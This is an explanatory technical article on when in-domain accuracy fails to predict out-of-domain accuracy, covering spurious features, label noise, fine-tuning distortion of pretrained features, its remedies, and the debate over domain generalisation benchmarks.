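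Suppose there is one core feature, *x*, and one spurious feature, *z*. Let *y* = *x* + ε, where ε has variance 1, and let *z* = *y* + noise, where the noise has variance 1 in domain and 9 out of domain. A regression on *x* alone predicts *x*, so its error is ε and its loss is 1 in both domains. With both features, the best in-domain prediction is the average of *x* and *z*. Its error is half of ε minus half of the noise in *z*, so its loss is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 in domain and 1/4 + 9/4 = 2.5 out of domain.

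| Features used | ID loss | OOD loss with ID coefficients | OOD loss with OOD coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x* and *z* | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The loss falls in the last column, which follows the printed formula. With the in-domain coefficients, the second feature does harm once its noise variance out of domain exceeds 3. The noise has to increase for this to happen, but the theorem's condition concerns only the size of the change. If the noise vanished out of domain, the loss in this example would fall to 0.25.

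The regression relies on *z* because *x* leaves part of *y* unexplained. *Invariant Risk Minimization* has nearly the same regression with noisier targets. When ε has variance 10 and the noise in *z* has variance 1, the spurious feature *z* gets a weight of 10/11 and the core feature *x* only 1/11. If *x* determined *y* exactly, the weight on *z* would be zero and there would be no trade-off.

Teney and colleagues write that the result also holds for classification, but they prove it only for squared error in linear regression. In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, extra noise reversed the ranking of two classifiers, which is an example of the same effect on accuracy. When reviewers asked why the theorem covers only linear models, Teney and colleagues replied that the trade-off would be less surprising in more flexible models.

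A derivation in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) does not need linearity. Suppose that outside the training domain the spurious feature adds nothing about *y* once the core feature is known. Take any predictor *h*, and let *h̄* be its average over the values of the spurious feature. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar h-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h-\bar h)^2\big].$$

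The last term is the error added by relying on the spurious feature, and it is positive whenever that feature changes the output. However, the equation compares a predictor only with its own averaged version, and it does not cover ID performance.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports experiments, including one with boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, in which models relied more on spurious features and had lower ID test loss when those features were easier to learn. The paper's result for OOD data, where core and spurious features are independent, is weaker. A lower bound on the OOD loss rises with reliance on spurious features, but this does not prove that the loss itself rises.

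### More data from the same place

Collecting more photographs from the same source does not remove the trade-off, because the background's 90% reliability is a property of the source. More data even makes a developer more likely to make the bad choice, which is to rely on the background. If the developer checks both features on 20 labelled photographs, the outline will do at least as well as the background about one time in seven, and the developer may then choose the outline by luck. With 200 photographs, the outline will do at least as well less than once in 10,000 times.

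Teney and colleagues argue that more samples can cover more kinds of input, but the coverage stays as uneven as the data source. They cite evidence that CLIP's robustness comes from the distribution of its training data, not the amount. The findings of *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) are consistent with this. All the models in that study lost accuracy when spurious cues were absent, and the cues they had learned depended far more on their training data than on their architecture or training method. The CLIP models, which had different and larger training sets, were the most robust.

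*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 models that handle both images and text. Larger models were no longer more robust when the biases were complex, but the size and curation of the training set were still linked to accuracy on the worst-served group of images. The link with training set size is compatible with the argument above, although it seems to favour quantity, because the comparison does not isolate the effect of more data from one source. The models came from 24 different training sets, so a larger set could also be more varied.

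Training data from another domain can change what ERM learns. If a share *q* of the training photographs came from the second domain, the background would give the right label for (90 − 80*q*)% of the whole set. Once *q* exceeds 18.75%, the background is right less often than the outline, which is right 75% of the time, so ERM favours the outline. The resulting model scores 75% in both domains, which is 15 points lower in the first domain and 65 points higher in the second than a model that uses the background.

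*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a similar trade-off in two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The researchers fine-tuned both models, varying the share of training examples with spurious correlations from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, accuracy increased on held-out examples with spurious correlations and decreased on ordinary examples.

### The size of the shift

Keeping the outline at 75% and the background at 90% in domain, the slope depends only on how reliable the background is outside.

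| Background's reliability outside | Slope | OOD accuracy of the best ID model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 90% |
| 80% | 0.33 | 80% |
| 75% | 0 | 75% |
| 60% | −1 | 60% |
| 10% | −4.33 | 10% |

If the background becomes only slightly less reliable, the line gets flatter, but the best ID model is still the best choice. The slope turns negative only when the background becomes less reliable than the outline. This is one reason a larger shift makes a negative relation more likely. Another reason, according to Teney and colleagues, is that a larger shift makes more features spurious.

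They use this idea to order the five patterns by the size of the shift. The order starts with a rising line (ImageNet to its remake), followed by a vertical line or no clear trend (sketches to photographs), then a falling line (Camelyon17), and finally a low horizontal line (infographics to quick drawings).

Teney and colleagues call this ordering "rather informal", and the two-feature example shows that it is too simple. The vertical line appears when the outline and the background are equally reliable in domain, whatever happens outside it, so the size of the shift alone cannot distinguish it from the falling line. The low horizontal line appears only if the core feature, the outline, also fails outside the domain, which the example does not allow. If the outline's reliability outside is *c*′, the slope becomes (*t* − *c*′)/(*s* − *c*), which is zero when both features are equally poor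 there.

A shift that looks large doesn't have to produce a falling line either. New cameras, lighting and scenery can change every pixel and still leave the background a better guide than the outline. Swapping two familiar backgrounds adds nothing new to the pictures but can reverse the ranking. Teney and colleagues suggest replacing their single scale with separate scales for diversity shift and correlation shift. In the example, unfamiliar scenery would be a diversity shift and the swap a correlation shift.

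## How do label noise and long training make the relation negative?

Even features that don't predict the label can cause a negative relation. When a training label is wrong, the core feature predicts a different label from the one given, so a model has to memorise the example through nuisance features, such as the scatter of twigs in a photograph. Sanyal and colleagues found that memorising wrong labels can change the relation between in-domain and out-of-domain performance from positive to negative.

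### Wrong labels on digits and satellite images

One of their experiments used Colored MNIST with a varying share of flipped labels. They set the strength of the link between colour and label at 0.35 and 0.7 in two training domains and at 0.1 in the test domain, which had no flipped labels. They trained three-layer networks of different widths until each one fitted every training example. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were flipped, but the relation became negative when more were flipped.

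The other experiment uses satellite images from the FMoW collection, limited to five kinds of object. The team paired kinds of object with regions of the world, and 90% of the training images matched these pairings, which made the region a spurious feature. The OOD images came from later dates. The team trained more than 400 networks in total, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and regularisation, and compared clean labels with a label-noise rate of 0.5.

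| Training labels | Fitted every training example? | Region linked to object? | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | yes | positive relation |
| Noise rate 0.5 | yes | yes | negative relation |
| Noise rate 0.5 | no | yes | weaker positive relation |
| Noise rate 0.5 | yes | no | almost no relation |

In these images the negative relation therefore needed wrong labels, training that fits them exactly, and a spurious link between region and object.

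A noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, though the networks could still learn something, because with five classes the right label remains the most common if the wrong labels spread evenly over the other four. Carefully labelled datasets are far cleaner. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Recht and colleagues tested agreed with 98.4% of the original test labels, so no more than about 2% of those labels can be random errors. Labels that developers collect automatically from the web may be much worse. Sanyal and colleagues give no measured noise rates for ordinary datasets, and they compare only 0 and 0.5 on the satellite images, so it is unclear how much noise would change the sign of the relation there.

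### The theorem

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a bound for a linear classifier, which labels an input *x* by the sign of its score *ŵ*·*x*. They split the coordinates of *x* into signal coordinates, which are enough to label every input correctly, and nuisance coordinates. The shift adds a random vector δ to each input, and δ is zero on the signal coordinates. A classifier with no weight on the nuisance coordinates would therefore have the same accuracy in both domains.

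Let *N* be the number of nuisance coordinates on which the classifier has a nonzero weight, and let ν be the average of δ. The theorem has three conditions.

- Each of these *N* weights has a size between τ and *M*.
- The shift pushes against the weights on average. Formally, −Σ*ŵᵢνᵢ* is at least γ Σ|*ŵᵢ*| for some γ above zero, where both sums run over the *N* coordinates.
- Positive scores are small. The largest of them, *C*, is at most τγ*N*.

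If the coordinates of δ are independent and each has a spread of at most σ (strictly, a sub-Gaussian parameter), then for any input with a positive score

$$\Pr\big(\hat w\cdot(x+\delta)\le 0\big)\;\ge\;1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{N\,(\tau\gamma-C/N)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

The score starts at *C* or less. The shift lowers it by at least τγ*N* on average, because the sizes of the *N* weights add up to at least τ*N*. The new score is therefore at or below zero on average, and its spread around that average is at most σ*M*√*N*. A standard tail bound then gives the formula. The average drop grows in proportion to *N* and the spread only to √*N*, so a classifier with many nuisance weights almost always changes its answer.

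For example, suppose all the nuisance weights have size 0.1, γ is 0.25, σ is 0.5 and *C* is 1. With 40 nuisance weights, the bound is zero. With 60, at least 57% of the shifted inputs that had a positive score no longer have one, and with 100, at least 99% no longer do.

The third condition does not have to hold for every input. If only some inputs have small scores, a corollary gives a similar bound proportional to their share. In a simulation, the share of inputs with small enough scores was very close to the measured OOD error.

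The theorem establishes only part of the argument that label noise leads to a negative relation. It bounds the OOD error of one classifier and includes neither label noise nor ID accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues remark that one minus the share of low-scoring inputs is an upper limit on the ID error, but this cannot be right in general, because their definition of that share does not refer to the true labels. They also prove that label noise can enlarge the nuisance weights of the classifier that fits all the data with the smallest weights. However, that result gives a minimum size for the largest nuisance weight, while the first condition requires a minimum size for the smallest nonzero weight. The rest of the argument depends on simulations.

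### More data, more wrong labels

The simulated inputs had one signal coordinate and 299 nuisance coordinates, and the team flipped 20% of the training labels. As the training set grew, ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell, but both rose when no labels were flipped.

At a 20% noise rate, 300 examples include 60 wrong labels and 3,000 include 600. The signal coordinate cannot help fit the wrong labels, so training puts weight on more nuisance coordinates, and the weights grow. This does little harm in domain because the nuisance coordinates of a new input are random and average zero, so their effects on the score mostly cancel, while the extra correct labels improve the use of the signal. Out of domain, the shift pushes every nuisance coordinate against its weight, so the effects add up.

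That happens because Sanyal and colleagues built the shift from the trained classifier. They moved the inputs along each nuisance coordinate by 0.25 on average, in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The straight line in Miller and colleagues' Gaussian account requires a shift that is independent of the classifier, but this one directly opposes the classifier's weights. When Sanyal and colleagues turned the shift away from direct opposition, the relation stayed negative up to an angle of about 45° and then became more positive as the angle approached 90°. A random direction in 299 dimensions is almost always within about ten degrees of a right angle to the weights, so the simulation gives little reason to expect a negative relation under a shift unrelated to them. In the satellite images, the link between region and object may have supplied the necessary alignment, which would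 explain why the relation disappeared without that link.

Wrong labels also take longer to learn than right ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves this for a small convolutional network whose inputs each combine a signal patch with a noise patch. Early in training, the network fits every correctly labelled example and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true classes. Later it memorises some of the mislabelled examples through their noise patches. Its test error is then at least half the lower of the two classes' label-flip rates, though the test inputs in the proof reuse noise patches from the training set. Both this result and the positive relation among the satellite networks that had not fitted all their training data support stopping early when labels are noisy.

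### From pretrained to fine-tuned

Long training can also reduce OOD accuracy when the labels are clean, if the model already performs well out of domain before that training starts. Developers now build many classifiers by taking a model pretrained on a large, varied collection of images and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data for their own task.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Pretrained networks rose above the usual line, reached peak effective robustness partway through, and then fell back towards the line. Networks trained from random starting weights showed no such peak. Larger and more varied pretraining data made the peak higher. At its peak, one network correctly labelled 10% of the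 ImageNet images that every standard model got wrong, so it did not share the ordering of easy and hard images that Mania and Sra's explanation relies on.

Both accuracies kept rising while effective robustness fell, so the relation was not yet negative. On the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10, a model with 90% ID accuracy should have 79.5% on the remade test set, and one with 95% should have 87.8%. If a hypothetical network's ID accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and its accuracy on the remade set rises from 82.5% to 88%, it gains 5.5 points out of domain, but its effective robustness drops from 3 points to 0.2.

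Forgetting the pretraining data does not seem to be the whole explanation. A network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures mixed in kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet instead of falling to 39%, but its effective robustness was no higher.

On larger shifts, OOD accuracy itself can fall. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* with CLIP, which can classify images before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a large CLIP model on ImageNet raised its ID accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. With a smaller CLIP model, raising the learning rate from very small to moderate increased ID accuracy by 5 points and reduced OOD accuracy by 8. Two other learning rates gave ID accuracies only 0.3 points apart but OOD accuracies up to 8 points apart. A developer selecting by ID accuracy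 would have chosen the model that did worse under shift in the first learning-rate comparison and had almost no basis for choosing in the second.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer, or head, and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Full fine-tuning had higher average ID accuracy (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower average accuracy over ten OOD test sets (59.3% against 66.2%).

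The largest gap came from DomainNet, where the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning scored 55.5% on these and linear probing 79.7%. But linear probing also scored higher in domain, so this is not an example of the trade-off. Without DomainNet, the average OOD gap shrinks from 7 points to 5. On the remade CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, which are close to the originals, full fine-tuning did better.

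An invented example with two input coordinates shows the mechanism. The right answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the model predicts *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂), where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the pretrained features and *v* is the head. The features start perfect (*b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1), the head starts at zero, and *x*₂ is always zero in the training data.

Linear probing moves *v* to 1, which makes the model right on every input. Full fine-tuning changes *v* and *b*₁ together, but it cannot change *b*₂, because *x*₂ is zero in every training example and the gradient for *b*₂ is therefore zero. If the training steps are small, *b*₁² − *v*² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends with *v* at about 0.79 and *b*₁ at about 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model is right on every training example. But it now predicts *x*₁ + 0.79*x*₂, which is wrong whenever *x*₂ is not zero, because *v* has adjusted to the new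 *b*₁ while *b*₂ has stayed the same.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features and a shift into directions that the training data does not cover. If the pretrained features are slightly wrong, full fine-tuning also has lower ID error than linear probing, because it can correct the features in the directions that the data covers. Real networks match this theory only in part. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved more, as predicted, but the OOD features moved almost as much.

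### Does it still happen?

Fine-tuning models like CLIP can raise in-domain accuracy while lowering out-of-domain accuracy. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, report that plain fine-tuning on ImageNet raised a CLIP model's in-domain accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3% and lowered its out-of-domain average from 58.7% to 54.9%. Within that average, accuracy rose by 9 points on a close remake of ImageNet but fell by almost 12 on paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

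The sign of the relation again depends on which models are compared. It is negative between the original model and the fine-tuned one, but across the six fine-tuning methods in the same comparison, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy mostly rise together (Spearman's coefficient is 0.89).

Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, followed six CLIP-type models through training. They selected checkpoints by how well the model matched images with class names in the training domain. They also measured how well it matched images with descriptions that left out the class name. On datasets with different classes, the description-matching score peaked before the selected checkpoint in 65 of 72 cases, compared with 11 of 24 in the training domain. After an early peak, the score typically fell by only 1.2 to 1.7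 points, depending on the training method. Each case is a single run, and which checkpoint scores best is always partly luck, but luck alone would not explain the gap between the two shares.

*Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also finds that as fine-tuning continues, CLIP fits ID data better but gradually generalises less well. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) and *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describe a similar pattern in language models, where generalisation peaks early.

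A larger pretraining set does not guarantee that a model stays robust after fine-tuning. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on one of eight ImageNet variants and tested them on the other seven. CLIP models pretrained on two billion images were the most robust before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on small datasets they were less robust than models pretrained on far fewer images. The supervised models did not show this sharp drop in robustness. For one network pretrained only on ImageNet, plain fine-tuning even raised average accuracy on the other variants by 1.3 points.

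### What the remedies cost

The remedies differ in how they limit the change to the pretrained model, and most of them cost little or no ID accuracy.

| Remedy | Experiment | ID accuracy, plain fine-tuning → remedy | OOD accuracy, plain fine-tuning → remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early, using OOD labels | Kumar and colleagues, ten shifts | not reported | 59.3% → 61.3% |
| Train only the last layer | the same | 85.1% → 82.9% | 59.3% → 66.2% |
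| Train the last layer first, then all layers | the same | 85.1% → 85.7% | 59.3% → 68.9% |
| Average the weights from before and after | Wortsman and colleagues, large CLIP | 86.2% → 86.8% | 68.6% → 76.9% |
| Regularise the change in features | Suzuki and colleagues, smaller CLIP | 81.3% → 82.5% | 54.9% → 63.2% |

Early stopping is better suited to label noise than to distorted features. In the theory of Kumar and colleagues, the features become distorted from the start of training, so no stopping point matches linear probing when the pretrained features are good enough. In their experiments, early stopping gained only two points, even though they chose both the stopping point and the learning rate on the OOD test data, which developers can rarely do. The networks that Andreassen and colleagues studied were still improving in both domains when their effective robustness peaked, so stopping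 at that peak would forgo further improvement.

Training the last layer first gives the head a good starting position, so the features need to move less. In the invented example, the head is already at 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so the loss is zero and nothing changes. On one dataset, the features moved about 20 times less than under plain fine-tuning. The method matched or beat plain fine-tuning in domain on five of the six datasets that Kumar and colleagues used. On the sixth, which contains satellite images, it scored 51.8% against 56.5% for plain fine-tuning.

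Weight averaging needs no further training. If θ₀ holds the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the weights after it, the new model uses (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, and Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new domain. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned network apparently stays close enough to the original that the models in between are also accurate, whereas averaging two networks that started from separate random weights usually produces a useless one. On six further shifts, averaging lowered in-domain performance by at most 0.3 points and raised out-of-domain performance by 1.7 to 23.2 points. In-domain performance on ImageNet fell by 1.5 points, however, when only the last layer had been trained. Onda and colleagues found that averaging recovered part of the lost ability to match descriptions.

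Regularisation methods differ widely. In tests by Wortsman and colleagues, a simple penalty on the distance from the original weights never beat the best averaged models. Suzuki and colleagues let the features move but penalise moving them by different amounts for different images and captions, which preserves the features' relative positions. Their method requires an extra set of captioned images. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) constrains the function the model computes rather than its weights, and reports gains in both domains across several CLIP models.

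The best remedy also depends on the pretrained model. For the network pretrained only on ImageNet, Hwang and colleagues averaged the original weights with those of three fine-tuned versions. This gave the largest average gain on the other variants, 3.9 points, compared with 0.7 for linear probing. For the CLIP models pretrained on two billion images, linear probing did best.

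## How common is the negative relation in real datasets?

Swapped backgrounds, wrong labels and long fine-tuning can each produce a negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy. But researchers built many of the examples so far to show this relation, and a developer needs to know how often it occurs in datasets that weren't built for that purpose. Two studies from 2022 disagree. Wenzel and colleagues found no negative relation in any of 172 pairs of datasets. Teney and colleagues wrote that this did not match their experience, looked for negative relations in popular datasets, and found several.

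### 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel and colleagues grouped 36 image datasets into ten tasks. Datasets in the same task share their labels but come from different sources, such as sketches and photographs of the same kinds of object. The team fine-tuned networks of nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, on one dataset each. They then tested each network on held-out images from that dataset and on the other datasets in the task. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, how they randomly altered the training images, how many of those images they used, and whether they trained every layer or only the last.

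OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy for only some pairs, but ID accuracy still predicted OOD accuracy better on average than any other measure the team computed from ID data. Those measures included how well a network's confidence matched its accuracy and how well it withstood adversarial attacks (tiny image changes designed to cause errors). Only accuracy on a further OOD dataset was a better predictor. The team also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many measured ones. One factor accounted for accuracy on ID, corrupted and attacked images. Another appeared almost only in the OOD scores, so part of OOD performance varies separately from ID accuracy.

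The architectures ranked almost the same in domain and out of domain when their errors were averaged over all the datasets. DeiT, a vision transformer, had the lowest average error both in domain (10.1%) and out of domain (36.4%), and DenseNet169 had the highest (14.5% and 44.3%). Wenzel and colleagues advised developers who want robustness to concentrate on in-domain accuracy. They wrote that trade-offs might exist but "may not be very common in non-adversarially chosen test sets".

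Their choice of networks made a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy hard to find. Before the main experiments, they tried many learning rates and training lengths on part of the data and kept four combinations that included the best performers for each architecture. They did not repeat any configuration with a second random seed. Some of their networks do have low ID accuracy, but many of these probably scored low because they had only ten training images per class, not because they avoided a spurious feature. A network trained on too little data usually does worse on every dataset, which produces a positive relation or none.

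### Tumours at a new hospital

Teney and colleagues looked most closely at Camelyon17, which Wenzel and colleagues had also used. The task is to detect whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another, and signs of how a hospital stains its slides or collects its samples can act as spurious features.

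Teney and colleagues started with ten DenseNet-121 networks, which the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network from random weights, using ten new seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordinary classifiers.

They then repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 last layers side by side and penalises them for relying on the same features. Its loss is

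$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla g_i(h)\cdot\nabla g_j(h).$$

Here *h* is the list of features that the frozen network computes for image *x*, and ∇*gᵢ*(*h*) measures how strongly the top output of classifier *i* responds to each feature. The product is large when two classifiers rely on the same features. With two features, for example, the product is 2 if both classifiers have weights of (1, 1), and 0 if one has (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1). The team used 24 classifiers and λ = 10 because these settings gave a wide spread of ID accuracies. This produced another 24,000 classifiers.

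Each of the ten networks has its own plot, and OOD accuracy differs greatly between them. The OOD axis runs from 45% to 70% for two networks and from 65% to 90% for another, although their ID accuracies are similar. Within each plot, the ordinary classifiers form a tight cluster near the top of the ID range. The retraining seed hardly mattered, but when the number of epochs was varied, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose for nearly all the networks, though only over a short range. In close-up plots that use a second OOD test set, each cluster spans no more than about two percentage points on either axis.

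The diverse classifiers cover much more of the plot, and they clearly show OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rises. In some plots, OOD accuracy first rises with ID accuracy, then peaks and falls as ID accuracy continues to improve. In others the shape is hard to make out, which Teney and colleagues attribute to large regions of the plot that even this method left empty.

A feature does not have to point the wrong way to produce such a peak. In an invented example, a core feature and a spurious feature each equal the label (+1 or −1) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Outside, the spurious feature's signal shrinks to a fraction *m* of its former strength. A classifier takes the sign of the core feature plus *w* times the spurious one, with *w* between 0 and 1. The Gaussian formula then gives

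$$\text{ID} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right), \qquad \text{OOD} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+mw}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right).$$

As *w* increases to 1, ID accuracy keeps rising, but OOD accuracy peaks at *w* = *m*. With *m* = 0.5, both start at 84.1%, and OOD accuracy rises to 86.8% while ID accuracy rises to 91.0%. OOD accuracy then falls to 85.6% as ID accuracy gains another 1.1 points. The relation is therefore positive over most of the ID range and negative only among the classifiers with the highest ID accuracy.

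The Camelyon17 result matters less to a developer than the plots of diverse classifiers suggest. Under ordinary training, the number of epochs changed OOD accuracy by at most about two points, whereas the choice among ten networks with similar ID scores could change it by around twenty. All 25,000 classifiers also use the same ten sets of frozen features. The task itself doesn't force the trade-off. Teney and colleagues point out that the best methods for Camelyon17 at the time, which build in extra knowledge about the images, scored higher both ID and OOD than any of their own classifiers.

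### Five more datasets

To check whether Camelyon17 was an exception, the team tested five other datasets, which they say they picked from the literature without knowing what pattern to expect. They left out the diversity method and used ERM and several well-known variants, such as balancing the classes or training on blends of two examples (mixup). They repeated each experiment with ten seeds and plotted the scores from every epoch.

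| Dataset | Task | OOD score | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | sort abstracts of papers into 172 categories | accuracy in another period | clearly negative |
| Waterbirds | tell two classes of bird apart | accuracy in the worst group, with the usual backgrounds reversed | negative |
| CivilComments | detect toxic comments | accuracy in the worst group | negative after fine-tuning, almost no trade-off with frozen features |
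| WildTime-Yearbook | classify portraits as male or female | accuracy in another period | mostly positive, with a slight fall at the top |
| WildTime-MIMIC | predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | ranking quality (AUROC) in another period | mostly positive |

In every run, Teney and colleagues marked the epoch with the best ID score and the epoch with the best OOD score. On the abstracts, these form separate groups, and a developer who stops at the best ID score gets a model that does worse on the other period. Choosing between training methods by ID score causes the same problem. They concluded that ID validation was ill-suited both to deciding when to stop and to choosing a method. They plot the gaps but give no average. The plot of the abstracts spans about ten points on each axis. One of the Waterbirds plots spans about ten points of ID accuracy and 36 points of worst-group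 accuracy, so a bad choice can lower accuracy much more there.

The MIMIC hospital records were the one exception among the five datasets, and even there the issue was small. Selecting by OOD score would have helped slightly, but balancing the classes helped much more, and that gain was visible from the ID score alone.

Some of these cases are weaker evidence than others. Waterbirds is synthetic, and its creators deliberately reversed the link between bird and background. The OOD score for both Waterbirds and CivilComments is also worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A classifier that relies on the background becomes more accurate on birds in their usual setting and less accurate on the rest. When most ID images show birds in their usual setting, comparing average accuracy with worst-group accuracy is therefore likely to show a trade-off.

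The abstracts are a natural case of the negative relation, but spurious features may not fully explain it. Suppose a category makes up 30% of the papers in one period and 10% in the other. A classifier that picks this category less often for ambiguous abstracts will lose accuracy in the first period and gain it in the second, even if it uses the same features. This change in how common the categories are is called label shift. Some of the methods compared work by changing how often the classifier picks each category, so label shift could account for part of the trade-off between methods. It explains less well why the best epochs differ within a single method.

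On Yearbook, the relation is positive except for a small fall at the highest accuracies. Teney and colleagues argue that this fall matters because the leading models compete at those accuracies. They also found negative relations in other researchers' results, including three benchmarks for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Those researchers' experiments on question answering, where the shifts were milder, showed a positive relation.

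### From examples to a frequency

The preprint by Teney and colleagues reports negative relations "to different extent on four out of five" of the additional datasets. The final version drops "to different extent", which makes the count sound more certain than it is. Only the abstracts and Waterbirds datasets show a clear negative relation without further conditions.

Neither study can estimate how common the negative relation is, because the datasets were few and not drawn at random. If the 172 pairs were independent random draws from the shifts developers meet, the absence of any falling line would put the true share below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. But the pairs are not independent, since a task with ten datasets supplies 90 pairs from the same ten sources. If only the ten tasks count as separate draws, the share could be as high as 26%. The five datasets give even wider ranges.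 Four cases out of five would be compatible with any share from 28% to 99%, and two out of five with any share from 5% to 85%.

Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency is difficult to estimate, and claim only that nobody can know beforehand which pattern a new task will follow. Their examples show that the negative relation occurs, but it could still be rare.

The two studies also looked for different things. Wenzel and colleagues looked for a trend across architectures and settings, on plots that run from 0% to 100%. Teney and colleagues followed individual networks through training, where a fall of two points is visible. Both can be right about the same data. The ordinary Camelyon17 classifiers do form a vertical line when one plot combines all ten networks at a single training length.

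### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Researchers also disagree about the datasets. The field of domain generalisation develops training methods for unseen domains, and many of these methods try to make models ignore spurious features. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven datasets under equal conditions. Carefully implemented ERM, which makes no attempt to ignore spurious features, matched the best results on every dataset.

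Perhaps the special methods do not work. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues instead that most of the datasets contain no shift that makes reliance on spurious features harmful to accuracy. The paper uses "misspecified" in almost the opposite sense from Teney and colleagues. It calls a benchmark misspecified when ERM and OOD performance do not conflict, so a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well out of domain.

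The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and proves that the positive relation between in-domain and out-of-domain performance disappears when they hold. Three of its four authors had already described one such condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), where they say that the spurious correlations must reverse outside the training domain or their signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

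The invented Gaussian example illustrates "far enough". The classifier with *w* = 0 ignores the spurious feature and has 84.1% accuracy in both domains. Relying on both features equally (*w* = 1) is the best rule in domain and raises ID accuracy to 92.1%.

| Spurious signal left outside, *m* | OOD accuracy, *w* = 0 | Highest OOD accuracy for any *w* from 0 to 1 | OOD accuracy, *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
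| 1 (no change) | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 84.6% | 80.2% |
| 0 (no signal) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The classifier that uses both features scores lower than the one that ignores the spurious feature only when *m* is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. When *m* is 0.5, the spurious feature has lost half its signal, but using it would still raise the benchmark score. A researcher who invented a method for ignoring that feature would see the method score lower than ERM, and might wrongly conclude that it had failed to ignore the feature.

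In this example, OOD accuracy also depends on whether the signal-to-noise ratio falls because the signal shrinks or because the noise grows. Halving the signal gives the *w* = 1 classifier 85.6% OOD accuracy, which is better than ignoring the feature. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise also halves the ratio, but gives 81.4%, which is worse than ignoring the feature.

Whether a test domain reveals a model's reliance on a spurious feature also depends on the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a training domain to Colored MNIST. The performance gap between the worst domain and the typical one remained large when colour matched the label 70% of the time in the added domain. It was much smaller when colour mismatched the label 80% of the time, because the training data then included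 evidence that colour is unreliable.

### The audit

Salaudeen's team applied their conditions to DomainBed, the suite of datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled, and to WILDS, which holds ten datasets from real applications, including satellite images and the Camelyon17 tissue patches. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reports that out-of-domain accuracy still rises with in-domain accuracy in most of the leading datasets, and that only a few are well specified. To find more well-specified datasets, it recommends natural interventions, which are unplanned events, such as a pandemic, that disrupt existing correlations.

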